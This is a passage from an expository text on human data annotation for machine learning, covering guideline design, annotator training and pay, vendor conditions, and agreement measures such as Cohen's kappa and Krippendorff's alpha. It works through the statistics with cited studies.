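Some labels combine several judgements, and annotators can disagree about any of them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to find hostility to immigrants in German comments under political parties' TikTok videos. In their first pilot, ten annotators judged only whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was not far above chance (kappa = 0.175). The researchers read the answers and found that annotators drew the line between criticism of immigration policy and hostility to immigrants in different places.

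They replaced the question with two. The first was whether the comment referred to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy. The second was whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for instance through stereotypes or by blaming them for economic problems. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Six annotators voted as follows on four of the comments, given here in translation:

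| Comment | Refers to immigrants or policy (yes–no) | Portrays them negatively (yes–no) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of those who "immigrate" don't work | 6–0 | 6–0 | Anti-immigrant |
| A foreigner of 50 years' standing was never unemployed and took no money | 6–0 | 0–6 | Not |
| "terrible, the way you do politics" | 0–6 | 0–6 | Not |
| "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" | 6–0 | 4–2 | Anti-immigrant |

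With two questions, agreement on the final label reached an alpha (on the same scale as kappa) of 0.49 on 200 comments that all six people read, and 0.43 on 950 comments that three people read. This isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the measures differ, the annotators were new, and the researchers had dropped two of the eight recruits after a qualifying test, one of them for disagreeing with the rest.

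A clearer benefit of the split is that it showed annotators agreed less on the second question, where alpha was only 0.43 to 0.49, than on the first, where it was 0.57 to 0.59. Annotators still differed in how strict they were. In the main round, one labeled 37% of comments anti-immigrant, while three others labeled 16% or 17% that way. The strictest annotator differed most from the others on comments about welfare and economic competition and little on clear-cut topics, so it would be sensible to add more examples about welfare to the guidelines next.

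Dividing a task also changes the screen layout, which can change annotators' answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using the same definitions but five different layouts. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both labels were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language. The study had no independent standard for judging which figure was more accurate, and there may not be one for hate speech. A developer can at least keep the same layout throughout a project, so that the effect of a redesign isn't mistaken for a change in the data.

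### Piloting and revising

A pilot tests the guidelines more than the annotators. For one of their tasks, Nakamura and colleagues each decided whether each of 100 texts concerned an adversary's domestic politics, using rules based on a published article's description of the task. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to about 0.64.

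Memory could explain part of the rise, as could the researchers' knowledge of what they wanted the new rules to achieve. But most of the recent language models in the experiment also agreed better with the researchers under the revised guidelines, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. The models had no part in the revision, so the new wording probably caused much of the improvement. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply. Lay annotators may also struggle with long instructions, and the researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* mentioned that it is difficult to write guidelines that are complete without being too long.

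Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting by labelling a small random sample by hand, then revising the rules after reading every disagreement. Several language models can then label more texts, and people read the ones on which the models differ, which are the most likely to expose another gap in the rules. The revision ends when clearer wording no longer settles the disagreements. They also warn that a rule such as "when in doubt, answer no" can raise agreement while making the labels less valid, because annotators then answer "no" to every hard case, even when the correct answer is "yes".

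When annotators disagree, the developer has to find out why, because each cause needs a different remedy. *Data Annotation as Measurement* distinguishes five causes. If the rule was clear but a tired annotator marked a rude but true answer "false", the annotator needs feedback or a break. If the guidelines don't say how to label an answer with a wrong year, they need another rule. If a TikTok comment makes sense only with its video, no rule will help, and the developer has to supply the video or leave the comment out. If the answer depends on personal values, the guidelines have to state whose standard applies. The last cause is having the wrong annotator, as when a chatbot fills in a survey of human preferences.

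Managers sometimes treat all of these as carelessness, reject the work and refuse to pay for it. This is unfair, and it can't fix an unclear task, because the next group of annotators will have the same problem.

Revising the guidelines also leaves old labels that no longer fit the new rules. The two experienced annotators who made the reference labels for the restaurant reviews worked through 924 sentences in five batches. After each batch they discussed their differences and adjusted the guidelines, for example on job titles and references to national cuisines. Donhauser and colleagues report that a second pass then changed the marked words in 48 sentences, about 5% of the total.

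### Misread rules and copied examples

Annotators can misread guidelines that seem clear to their author. In the same study, two students thought that every sentence needed a label for all five categories. When a sentence praised the food and the service, they correctly marked both as positive, but they also marked ambience, price and the restaurant in general as "neutral", when they should have left those three unlabelled.

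This mistake greatly reduces agreement. Suppose a second student records only the two correct labels. The first student's five labels, compared with those two, have a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 57, although both students understood the sentence the same way. A mistake like this is systematic because the student repeats it in every sentence. The students had a written guide and an instructional video. A practice sentence about food alone, with the correct answer shown afterwards, might have revealed the problem in the first minute. Donhauser and colleagues kept the labels because they regarded the mistake as common and instructive.

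Examples help to prevent misreadings, but annotators who write their own text tend to copy the wording of the examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 sets of test questions written by crowd workers. The instructions contained 8.4 examples on average, and in a typical set 73% of them shared one pattern of words. The same pattern appeared in 61% of the questions that workers wrote. In one collection about how long events last, all the examples began with "How long", and so did 88% of the test questions, though workers could have used other wording, such as "What is the duration of…".

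To check whether "How long" was the natural way to ask, the researchers compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. The favoured pattern was much rarer without examples, so the examples were at least partly responsible for it.

A model trained on such data can look better than it is, because the test questions share the pattern. Across seven datasets, a small model trained on all the data had an average F1 of 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. When it was trained only on questions with the pattern, its score on the others fell to 42.2. A larger model was less affected, and today's models are far larger than either. But if every sample answer in the guidelines for writing demonstrations opens with a compliment to the user, many of the annotators' answers probably will too.

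More examples don't necessarily reduce repetition, since some of the datasets with the longest lists of examples had the strongest repetition. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random selection from a varied and growing pool of examples, and counting word patterns during annotation.

### Testing and training annotators

A qualifying test checks whether someone can apply the guidelines, and an attention check tests whether they are reading at all. Hakimi and colleagues used both. Their eight recruits first labelled 50 comments, mixed with attention checks that specified exactly which answers to select. The rate of these checks was about one in ten in this test, one in twenty in the pilot and about three in a hundred in the main round.

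One recruit got two of three attention checks right, below the required 80%, and had to leave. Three checks are very few for such a decision. Each check had two yes-or-no questions with set answers, so someone clicking at random would pass all three only once in 64 times. But an honest person who overlooks one check in twenty would fail 14% of the time. With ten checks and the same 80% threshold, that person would fail about 1% of the time, and the random clicker would almost never pass.

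The other recruit passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. Attention checks can't detect a misunderstanding, and the two students who wrote "neutral" everywhere would presumably have passed them too. Removing people for disagreeing is risky on a subjective question, because it raises agreement whether they misread the rules or merely hold an unusual view. Asking them to explain a few answers would help to tell which.

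Comparing annotators' answers with experts' answers is a firmer test. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators judged the feedback that language models gave on people's stories. They first read a tutorial and had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. After every batch, the researchers checked how much each person agreed with the others, their median time per story and how much that time varied, then graded the work of anyone who stood out. They replaced about 360 responses. Researchers can also test annotators during the ordinary work by mixing in unmarked questions that experts have already answered, known as hidden gold items.

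Training works better when annotators can discuss the task than when they only read instructions. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes five graduate students in political science who annotated contributions to a French citizens' consultation for €25 an hour. Before starting, they attended a live presentation, saw correct examples and completed three controlled exercises. A third of the way through, they met to discuss difficulties and contributions that two of them had annotated very differently. Their disagreement over how to divide up the texts then fell from 0.10 to 0.08, on a score where lower is better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since no comparison group continued without a meeting.

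Large projects can't hold a meeting with everyone. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), an in-house group had weekly calls and a chat channel, while an external group had only tutorials and written guidelines and never commented on them. The researchers used the in-house group's questions to improve the external group's materials. A developer who hears nothing from annotators shouldn't assume that the guidelines are clear.

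Annotators also keep learning after training ends. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators who marked attempts at social influence in texts became faster and more confident, and noticed more about the intentions behind a message and its possible consequences. An annotator's later labels may therefore follow different standards from the early ones, though they aren't necessarily more accurate. Having annotators redo some of their early items is an inexpensive way to check.

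### Pay, speed and fatigue

Paying annotators by the item encourages them to rush. At 6p a comment, someone who reads 100 an hour earns £6, while someone who skims 200 earns £12. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but the developer then has to know how long people really worked. Many studies pay a fixed sum based on an estimated time, which also encourages rushing if the estimate is too low.

Annotators' real hourly pay depends on the estimate of how long each comment takes. Hakimi and colleagues set pay at £9 an hour, regardless of the annotator's speed, and never withheld it for rejected work. Their budget works out at 24 seconds a comment in the qualifying test, 18 in the pilot and just under 10 in the main round. This may have been enough, since half the comments had 13 words or fewer and annotators get faster with practice. But anyone who needed 20 seconds a comment in the main round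 would have earned about £4.50 an hour and had a good reason to hurry.

A bonus for accuracy instead gives annotators a reason to be careful. Laux and colleagues offered half of their participants £3 on top of the basic £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Someone guessing between the two options would have a 5% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 53% for someone who is 75% accurate and 82% for someone who is 85% accurate.

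People offered a bonus spent 27% longer on each image, but their accuracy was only about two percentage points higher. The gain was statistically significant only for those with the detailed rules, who reached 86.7%. Extra effort helps little when annotators haven't been told how to decide borderline cases, so better guidelines are the safer choice for a developer who can pay for only one improvement. However, the experiment tested a bonus during a session of about five minutes, not a higher wage over weeks of work, and good evidence on how wages affect label quality is hard to find.

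Long sessions tire annotators, though the effect of fatigue is hard to isolate. Kern and colleagues had people go through up to 50 tweets twice. Annotators who judged offensiveness on the first pass marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive, compared with 54.4% for those who judged it on the second. Models also matched the second-pass labels less well. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason, but models showed no similar difference on hate speech. Showing each person the items in a random order is a simple precaution, because the answers people give when tired then don't all fall on the same items.

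### When a few people write most of the data

Giving good annotators as much writing work as they will take can fill the data with a few people's habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three well-known datasets written by crowd workers. In CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, five of the 132 writers produced about 70% of the questions. In OpenBookQA, which is about elementary science, one of the 84 writers produced 24%.

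The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to identify who had written a question. Its F1 scores for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers were between 76 and 91. The researchers then tested whether a question-answering model's accuracy depends on having trained on questions by the same writers. They held back all the questions by a group of five less productive writers, trained on the rest and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for every such group, by 12 to 23 percentage points. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

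Some writers might ask harder questions than others. To separate difficulty from familiarity, the researchers took the most productive writers and moved between 10% and 30% of each one's questions into the training data, keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the remaining questions were no easier than before. Moving the questions made little difference in the third dataset, MNLI, which had about 400,000 examples and a more even spread of writers.

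BERT is very small by current standards, and readers should not expect drops this large from a 2026 model. Geva and colleagues propose having different people write the training and test data, a precaution that takes little effort in any case. If the same people write both, a good score may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the writers.

Capping each annotator's share of the work conflicts with giving annotators more practice. A few well-trained people are the better choice for marking exact passages, because the developer wants everyone to follow one convention. Demonstrations and invented questions need variety, so a cap makes more sense there, even though it means training more people.

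### Working conditions at data vendors

Workers report that commercial annotation often lacks the preparation described above. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The union represents employees and contractors of Google's parent company, and TechEquity is a campaign group. Both want better conditions for these workers, and the figures are self-reported.

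Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these workers felt it was often too short for accurate work. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a complaint, so some workers evidently didn't know how their answers were judged. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for this time. Someone who worked 29 paid hours and waited another eight unpaid would in effect earn $11.76 an hour.

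Press reports describe similar problems. In 2023, six contractors for Google's Bard chatbot said their workloads were growing and their tasks were becoming more complex. According to Fortune (2023), they had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without expertise in either, and internal documents contained convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes. An independent study of 250 workers on five platforms found that they spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking tests. Their average pay was $2.15 an hour including that time, as TIME reported, or about $2.94 excluding it.

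None of these sources measured the accuracy of the labels, but they describe vague rules and a reward for speed, and the experiments above suggest that these conditions lead to errors. Even a careful lay annotator can't properly check a drug dose in three minutes.

### Spam and borrowed accounts

Vetting can fail as well. The best-documented case is Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was meant to use specialists to train Google's models. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation based on internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024. The documents record complaints of contributors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information" and submitting text generated by GPT. A former manager said that clients asked for people with particular degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them, and that the company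 once sent 800 spammers to a single team. Some of the spammers it caught came back by disguising their location.

Scale AI said the story contained many inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents are good evidence that spam entered the programme, but they don't show how much of it, if any, Google used for training.

The attempts to keep spammers out were crude. Landymore reports that some memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule shuts out honest workers too. More recently, agencies that manage over 10,000 contractors for OpenAI have audited them for using chatbots, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

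Even a sound qualifying test can fail if someone other than the person who took it does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. The buyer gets an account that has already passed whatever checks the original owner faced. A developer who relies on a vendor's vetting can repeat part of the test without notice during the project and compare the results with the account's original ones.

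## Measuring agreement and reading disagreement

Developers rarely have expert answers for more than a small part of their data, but they can give several annotators the same items and compare the labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. It needs a correction for chance, because two people who labeled the items without reading them would still agree on many.

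### Correcting for chance

Suppose two annotators judge whether 200 comments are harmful:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 20 | 10 |
| First annotator: harmless | 10 | 160 |

They agree on 180 comments, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each of them marked 30 comments, or 15%, as harmful. Two people who handed out labels at random at those rates would both choose "harmful" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the comments and both choose "harmless" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so they would agree on 0.745. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered:

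κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61.

Now suppose the annotators agree that 90 comments are "harmful" and 90 are "harmless", and still disagree on 20, with 10 in each direction. Raw agreement is again 0.90, but each annotator now uses each label half the time, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and κ rises to 0.80.

Both pairs disagreed on 20 comments, but the first pair disagreed on a much larger share of the comments that at least one annotator labeled "harmful". The first pair had 40 such comments and agreed on only 20 of them, while the second pair had 110 and agreed on 90. A developer who wants to find harmful comments has good reason to trust the second pair more.

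### More annotators, missing labels and rating scales

Cohen's kappa works for two people who have both labelled every item. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, six annotators split 4–2 on one TikTok comment. Seven of their 15 pairs agreed (six among the four and one between the other two), so agreement on that comment was 7/15, or 0.47. Fleiss's kappa averages this figure over all items and corrects it for chance agreement using the overall share of each label. It requires every item to have the same number of labels.

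Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. It compares the disagreement that the annotators produced with the disagreement they would produce if someone shuffled all their labels among the items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For the first set of comments above, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.256, or 0.61, the same as kappa to two decimal places. The two measures can differ even for two annotators with no missing labels, although *Counting on Consensus* describes them as mathematically equivalent in that case. Suppose a strict annotator marks 100 of the 200 comments as harmful and a lenient one marks only 20 of those 100. They agree on 120 comments, or 0.60. Kappa uses each annotator's own rate to calculate expected agreement, which is 0.50, so kappa is 0.20. Alpha uses their pooled labels, 30% of which are "harmful", so expected agreement is about 0.58 and alpha is 0.05.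 Alpha is the better choice if the developer wants annotators to be interchangeable, because it penalizes the difference in strictness.

On a rating scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa and the version of alpha for scales account for this. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

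| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | A first look, or alongside any of the others |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, categories, no missing labels |
| Weighted kappa | Two annotators, an ordered scale, no missing labels |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more annotators, categories, equal numbers of labels per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, categories or scales, missing labels allowed |
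| F1 | Marked passages |

Alpha can be calculated when labels are missing, but it doesn't show why they are missing. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who supplied a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Many of the group's apparent disagreements came from these blanks. Removing the annotator would change the agreement figure, but the new figure would describe only the remaining data. Removal might also discard real judgements, because the annotator may have left some items blank after deciding that the text expressed no clear emotion.

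### Rare labels

The gap between raw agreement and alpha can be much wider than in the invented example. Nakamura and colleagues, working as three annotators, agreed 90.0% of the time on whether 100 texts concerned commercial issues, but their alpha was only 0.372. On negative campaigning, they agreed 98.7% of the time and their alpha was 0.869.

The alpha of 0.372 reflects real disagreement about which texts had to do with commerce, although the three annotators agreed very well about which ones did not. Three people make 300 pairwise comparisons on 100 texts, and a text that splits them 2–1 produces two disagreements. Raw agreement of 0.900 therefore means that 15 texts split them. For alpha to be 0.372, only about 26 of their 300 labels can have been "yes", so all three can have said "yes" on three or four texts at most.

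Alpha is also unstable when a label is this rare. If one more person had said "yes" to a text that already had two votes, alpha would have risen from 0.37 to about 0.43. The best remedy is to label more texts. The developer can select extra texts that are likely to have the rare label, but alpha then describes the enriched sample rather than the original collection.

Another measure, Gwet's AC1, is less sensitive to rare labels because it calculates chance agreement differently. For the 200 comments, it gives 0.87 when harmful comments are rare and 0.80 when they are common, so it ranks the two pairs of annotators in the opposite order from kappa. A project that picks its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes agreement look high. It is safer to choose the measure beforehand and also publish the raw agreement and the share of each label.

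### Why marked passages need F1

Calculating kappa requires counting how often both annotators said "no". When people mark passages, there is no natural way to count these cases. A sentence of 10 words contains 55 possible stretches of consecutive words, and one of 20 words contains 210. Two annotators who each mark one phrase have implicitly both said "no" to almost all of these stretches.

F1 leaves out the passages that neither annotator marked. If both annotators marked *a* passages, one alone marked *b*, and the other alone marked *c*, F1 is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*). With 20 shared passages and 10 extra for each person, this is 40/60, or 0.67. F1 is the same whichever annotator serves as the reference, because swapping them only swaps precision and recall. Cohen's kappa approaches F1 as the number of joint "no" answers grows, so leaving out a chance correction loses little.

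The developer still has to decide what counts as the same passage. If one person marks "Personal" in a restaurant review and another marks "Das Personal", exact matching gives an F1 of zero. Counting shared words gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Donhauser and colleagues' study used exact matching, so part of the large disagreement it found over passages was about where a phrase begins. Reporting the shared-word score as well would show how much. *Counting on Consensus* also lists measures that give partial credit for near misses, such as gamma, which finds the best way to pair up two people's passages and then corrects for chance.

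### The customary thresholds

Researchers often describe kappa values with labels that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. A kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 is "moderate", up to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These cut-offs are conventions, and nobody derived them from how disagreement affects a model or anything else.

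Terms such as "substantial" and "moderate" also suggest more precision than most studies have. The first pair of annotators above had a kappa of 0.61, which is barely "substantial". If one of them had changed a single shared "harmful" to "harmless", kappa would have fallen to 0.58, which is "moderate". With 200 comments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.76. Because rare labels reduce kappa, the same people using the same guidelines can reach "moderate" agreement on one collection and "almost perfect" agreement on another.

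A better standard is the agreement that well-qualified people reach on the same question. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three specialists in communication, two of them senior professors, independently rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own questions, 21 in all. Alpha among the three specialists ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across questions, with a median of 0.55.

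| What the specialists rated | Weighted kappa for each pair | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the supporter gave practical advice | 0.77, 0.69, 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Whether the supporter explored the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76, 0.84, 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Whether the supporter shifted the focus to themselves | 0.82, 0.52, 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Whether the supporter paraphrased to show understanding | 0.47, 0.43, 0.37 | 0.43 |
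| Whether the response communicated an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.26, 0.62, 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Whether the responses were easy to understand | 0.28, 0.11, 0.41 | 0.28 |

The specialists agreed well when they could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, but less when they had to judge whether someone had conveyed understanding. An agreement threshold of 0.60 for every annotation question would have rejected some questions on which even specialists can't agree that well.

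The agreement scores for each pair of specialists are more informative than the median. On communicating understanding, two specialists agreed fairly well with each other (0.62) and poorly with the third, who seems to have used the term differently. The three had only a brief overview of each set of questions and no joint training, so specialists who had practised together would probably have agreed more often.

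Kumar and colleagues also show why F1 is a poor choice for ratings. It treats a 6 against a 7 as a complete mismatch. For one question on a seven-point scale, F1 between the specialists' median rating and the crowd's was 16.4. When the researchers split the scale into "low" and "high", F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they split it.

### Agreement without accuracy

Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct. When two annotators agree on 180 of 200 comments, exactly one of them is right about each of the other 20. Their average accuracy is 95% if they are right about all 180 and 5% if they are wrong about all 180. Agreement sets an upper limit on average accuracy but doesn't show how far below that limit the annotators are.

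Experts can make the same mistake because of what they know. For *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts and crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence said only that a physician was the first to identify "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as saying that haemophilia causes the disease, which they knew to be true, while crowd workers, who read more literally, marked no relation. Across all relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' was 0.79, but on "associated with" the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts only 0.31.

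Guidelines can also lead annotators to make the same mistake. Aroyo and Welty cite a well-known annotation project that told annotators to assume geographic relations are static. One sentence said that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital." Annotators who follow the rule will all agree that she is in the capital, although the sentence plainly means that she had left.

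In the empathy study, the crowd's average ratings were higher than the specialists' on 18 of the 21 questions. Crowd workers can agree closely with one another and still share a bias like this. The specialists' ratings may not be the right standard either. For six questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd's ratings matched these better than the specialists' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers suspect that politeness inflated both sets of ratings. Even so, agreement among specialists is weak evidence that their labels predict whether someone will feel supported.

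### Finding the cause of a disagreement

An agreement score can't distinguish a slip of the mouse from a deep difference of opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what an annotator believes the right label to be from how consistently the annotator expresses that belief. Beliefs can differ because of the rules, the text or the person, which gives four causes to test for:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
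|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Have annotators label some items again, or review their own labels and reasons | They change or withdraw the label |
| Unclear rules | Rewrite the rule and repeat the task | People agree more often |
| Ambiguous text | Add annotators and ask each one whether the other answer is also acceptable | The same items keep dividing people, who accept both answers |
| A real difference of view | Compare each person's labels across many items | The same people keep taking the same side, even after reading the other side's reasons |

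Disagreeing with the majority doesn't prove carelessness, so Aroyo and Welty first removed the least clear sentences. They then treated workers as unreliable only if they regularly disagreed with the crowd and no other workers generally agreed with them. They reported that these measures were more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) instead compares each annotator's votes with that annotator's usual labels. A "harmful" vote from someone who almost never uses that label is more likely to be a slip than one from someone who uses it often. Automatic filters need particular care, since *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that filtering out spammers distorts the distribution of labels.

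A test for unclear rules works better with new items as well as old ones, because annotators may remember discussing the old ones. Clearer rules removed much of the disagreement in Nakamura and colleagues' pilot. Disagreement that remains after a good revision is more likely to come from the text or the annotators.

Different kinds of annotators should have trouble with an ambiguous text. In the same study, crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that had divided the three researchers. This is useful evidence of ambiguity because the two groups differed in training and attention. But they followed the same rules, so an unclear rule could also have caused the disagreement.

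A difference of view shows up consistently across an annotator's items, as with the unusually strict annotator in Hakimi and colleagues' study. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical model for such cases that lets the correct label for an item differ between groups of annotators and separately estimates which answers are spam. However, the developer has to choose the groups, and the relevant ones may not be obvious. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which covers the task of identifying how neighbouring sentences connect, notes that nobody has linked differences on that task to annotators' demographics.

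In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three expert annotators described what toxic Reddit comments implied by answering a series of questions. They then compared their answers to 47 English comments and sorted the disagreements. One comment complained that President Erdoğan had abandoned secularism and wondered whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator had recorded that harm came to Muslim Turks, another that Erdoğan behaved badly, and the third that his government did. On reflection, they considered all three descriptions correct.

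The annotators originally gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings. However, the sample was small and included only comments on which the annotators had already agreed about the first few questions. They were also judging their own work and may have been generous.

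### Whether disagreement is information

Aroyo and Welty argue that the usual practice of treating disagreement as noise and removing it by voting discards information about the text. Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence saying that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus. They split over another sentence, which said that people used the insecticide DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Some chose "treats", since the shortage would otherwise hardly be relevant, and others chose "prevents". Aroyo and Welty propose using the votes to score how clearly a sentence expresses each relation. A sentence scores 1 if all the annotators choose the same relation. If they divide evenly between two, it scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, and counts for less in training.

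They also argue that longer guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels. Detailed instructions did help in Laux and colleagues' experiment with building entrances, but that task depended on an access standard. Whoever sets such a standard may decide that a doorstep over 2 cm is a barrier, and the annotators need to know. Guidelines can't decide what a sentence means in the same way. For example, they can't make a sentence about leaving the capital mean that someone is there.

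Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement over textual entailment is only noise. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

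They reasoned that random mistakes spread ratings more widely around one peak but don't create a second. For each pair of sentences, they fitted a single bell curve to most of the ratings, then a mixture that could have several peaks, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second peak. In one of these, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs had only one peak, so the usual assumption of a single answer was reasonable for them.

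In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they saw two words, 0.41 when they saw two sentences and 0.56 when they saw a paragraph followed by a sentence. Signs of a second peak in the ratings were also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain the wider spread, but tiredness alone shouldn't divide raters into two camps.

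Two peaks in the ratings show that a division among annotators is reproducible, but not that both sides are right. If a third of the annotators misread the instructions in the same way, their ratings would also form a second peak, and it would reappear in every new sample of similar people.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) gave disagreement between annotators the name many researchers now use. She argues that assuming a single "ground truth" ignores subjectivity and questions with several plausible answers, and that this affects how researchers collect data, train models and test them. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 346 papers for *The Consensus Trap*, go further and argue that the search for a single right answer erases people's perspectives. They also point out that annotators who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants.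 If so, some reported agreement comes from compliance.

The main reply is that much disagreement is plain error, which people admit when they see their own labels again. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 entailment items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, with the names removed. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

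One item stated that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and asked whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had said that it did, apparently by misreading cents as dollars. In the second round, all four annotators rejected this answer, including the one who had written it. Across the dataset, 188 of the 500 items contained at least one such error. The total number of different labels per item fell from 878 to 749, and alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. When the researchers instead kept only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha was 0.69.

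After the annotators rejected their own errors, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so some of the variation was real. But error and real variation are hard to separate. For the same newspaper item, another annotator answered that the $5 figure contradicted the text and later withdrew that answer, although two colleagues found the explanation acceptable. Some annotators may have changed their minds because a colleague's reason persuaded them, not because they had made a mistake.

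Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection that had already divided annotators, so their figure of 188 in 500 can't be generalized to ordinary data. For preference comparisons, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which over 30% of examples had some disagreement and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Developers should therefore look for errors before they preserve disagreement, without assuming that all disagreement is error.

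### Training on the spread of labels

Once the developer has removed the obvious errors, the model can learn from the remaining split. Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment harmful. The usual target is the majority label, "harmful", and the penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to "harmful". The penalty keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. A soft label keeps the split as the target, and the penalty becomes

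−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

| Model's probability of "harmful" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The soft-label penalty is lowest when the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.60, the share of annotators who chose that label. Using each annotator's label as a separate training example has the same effect, because averaging the penalty over six "harmful" copies and four "harmless" ones gives the same formula. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large study from 2025 in which these two simple methods did better than more complex ones.

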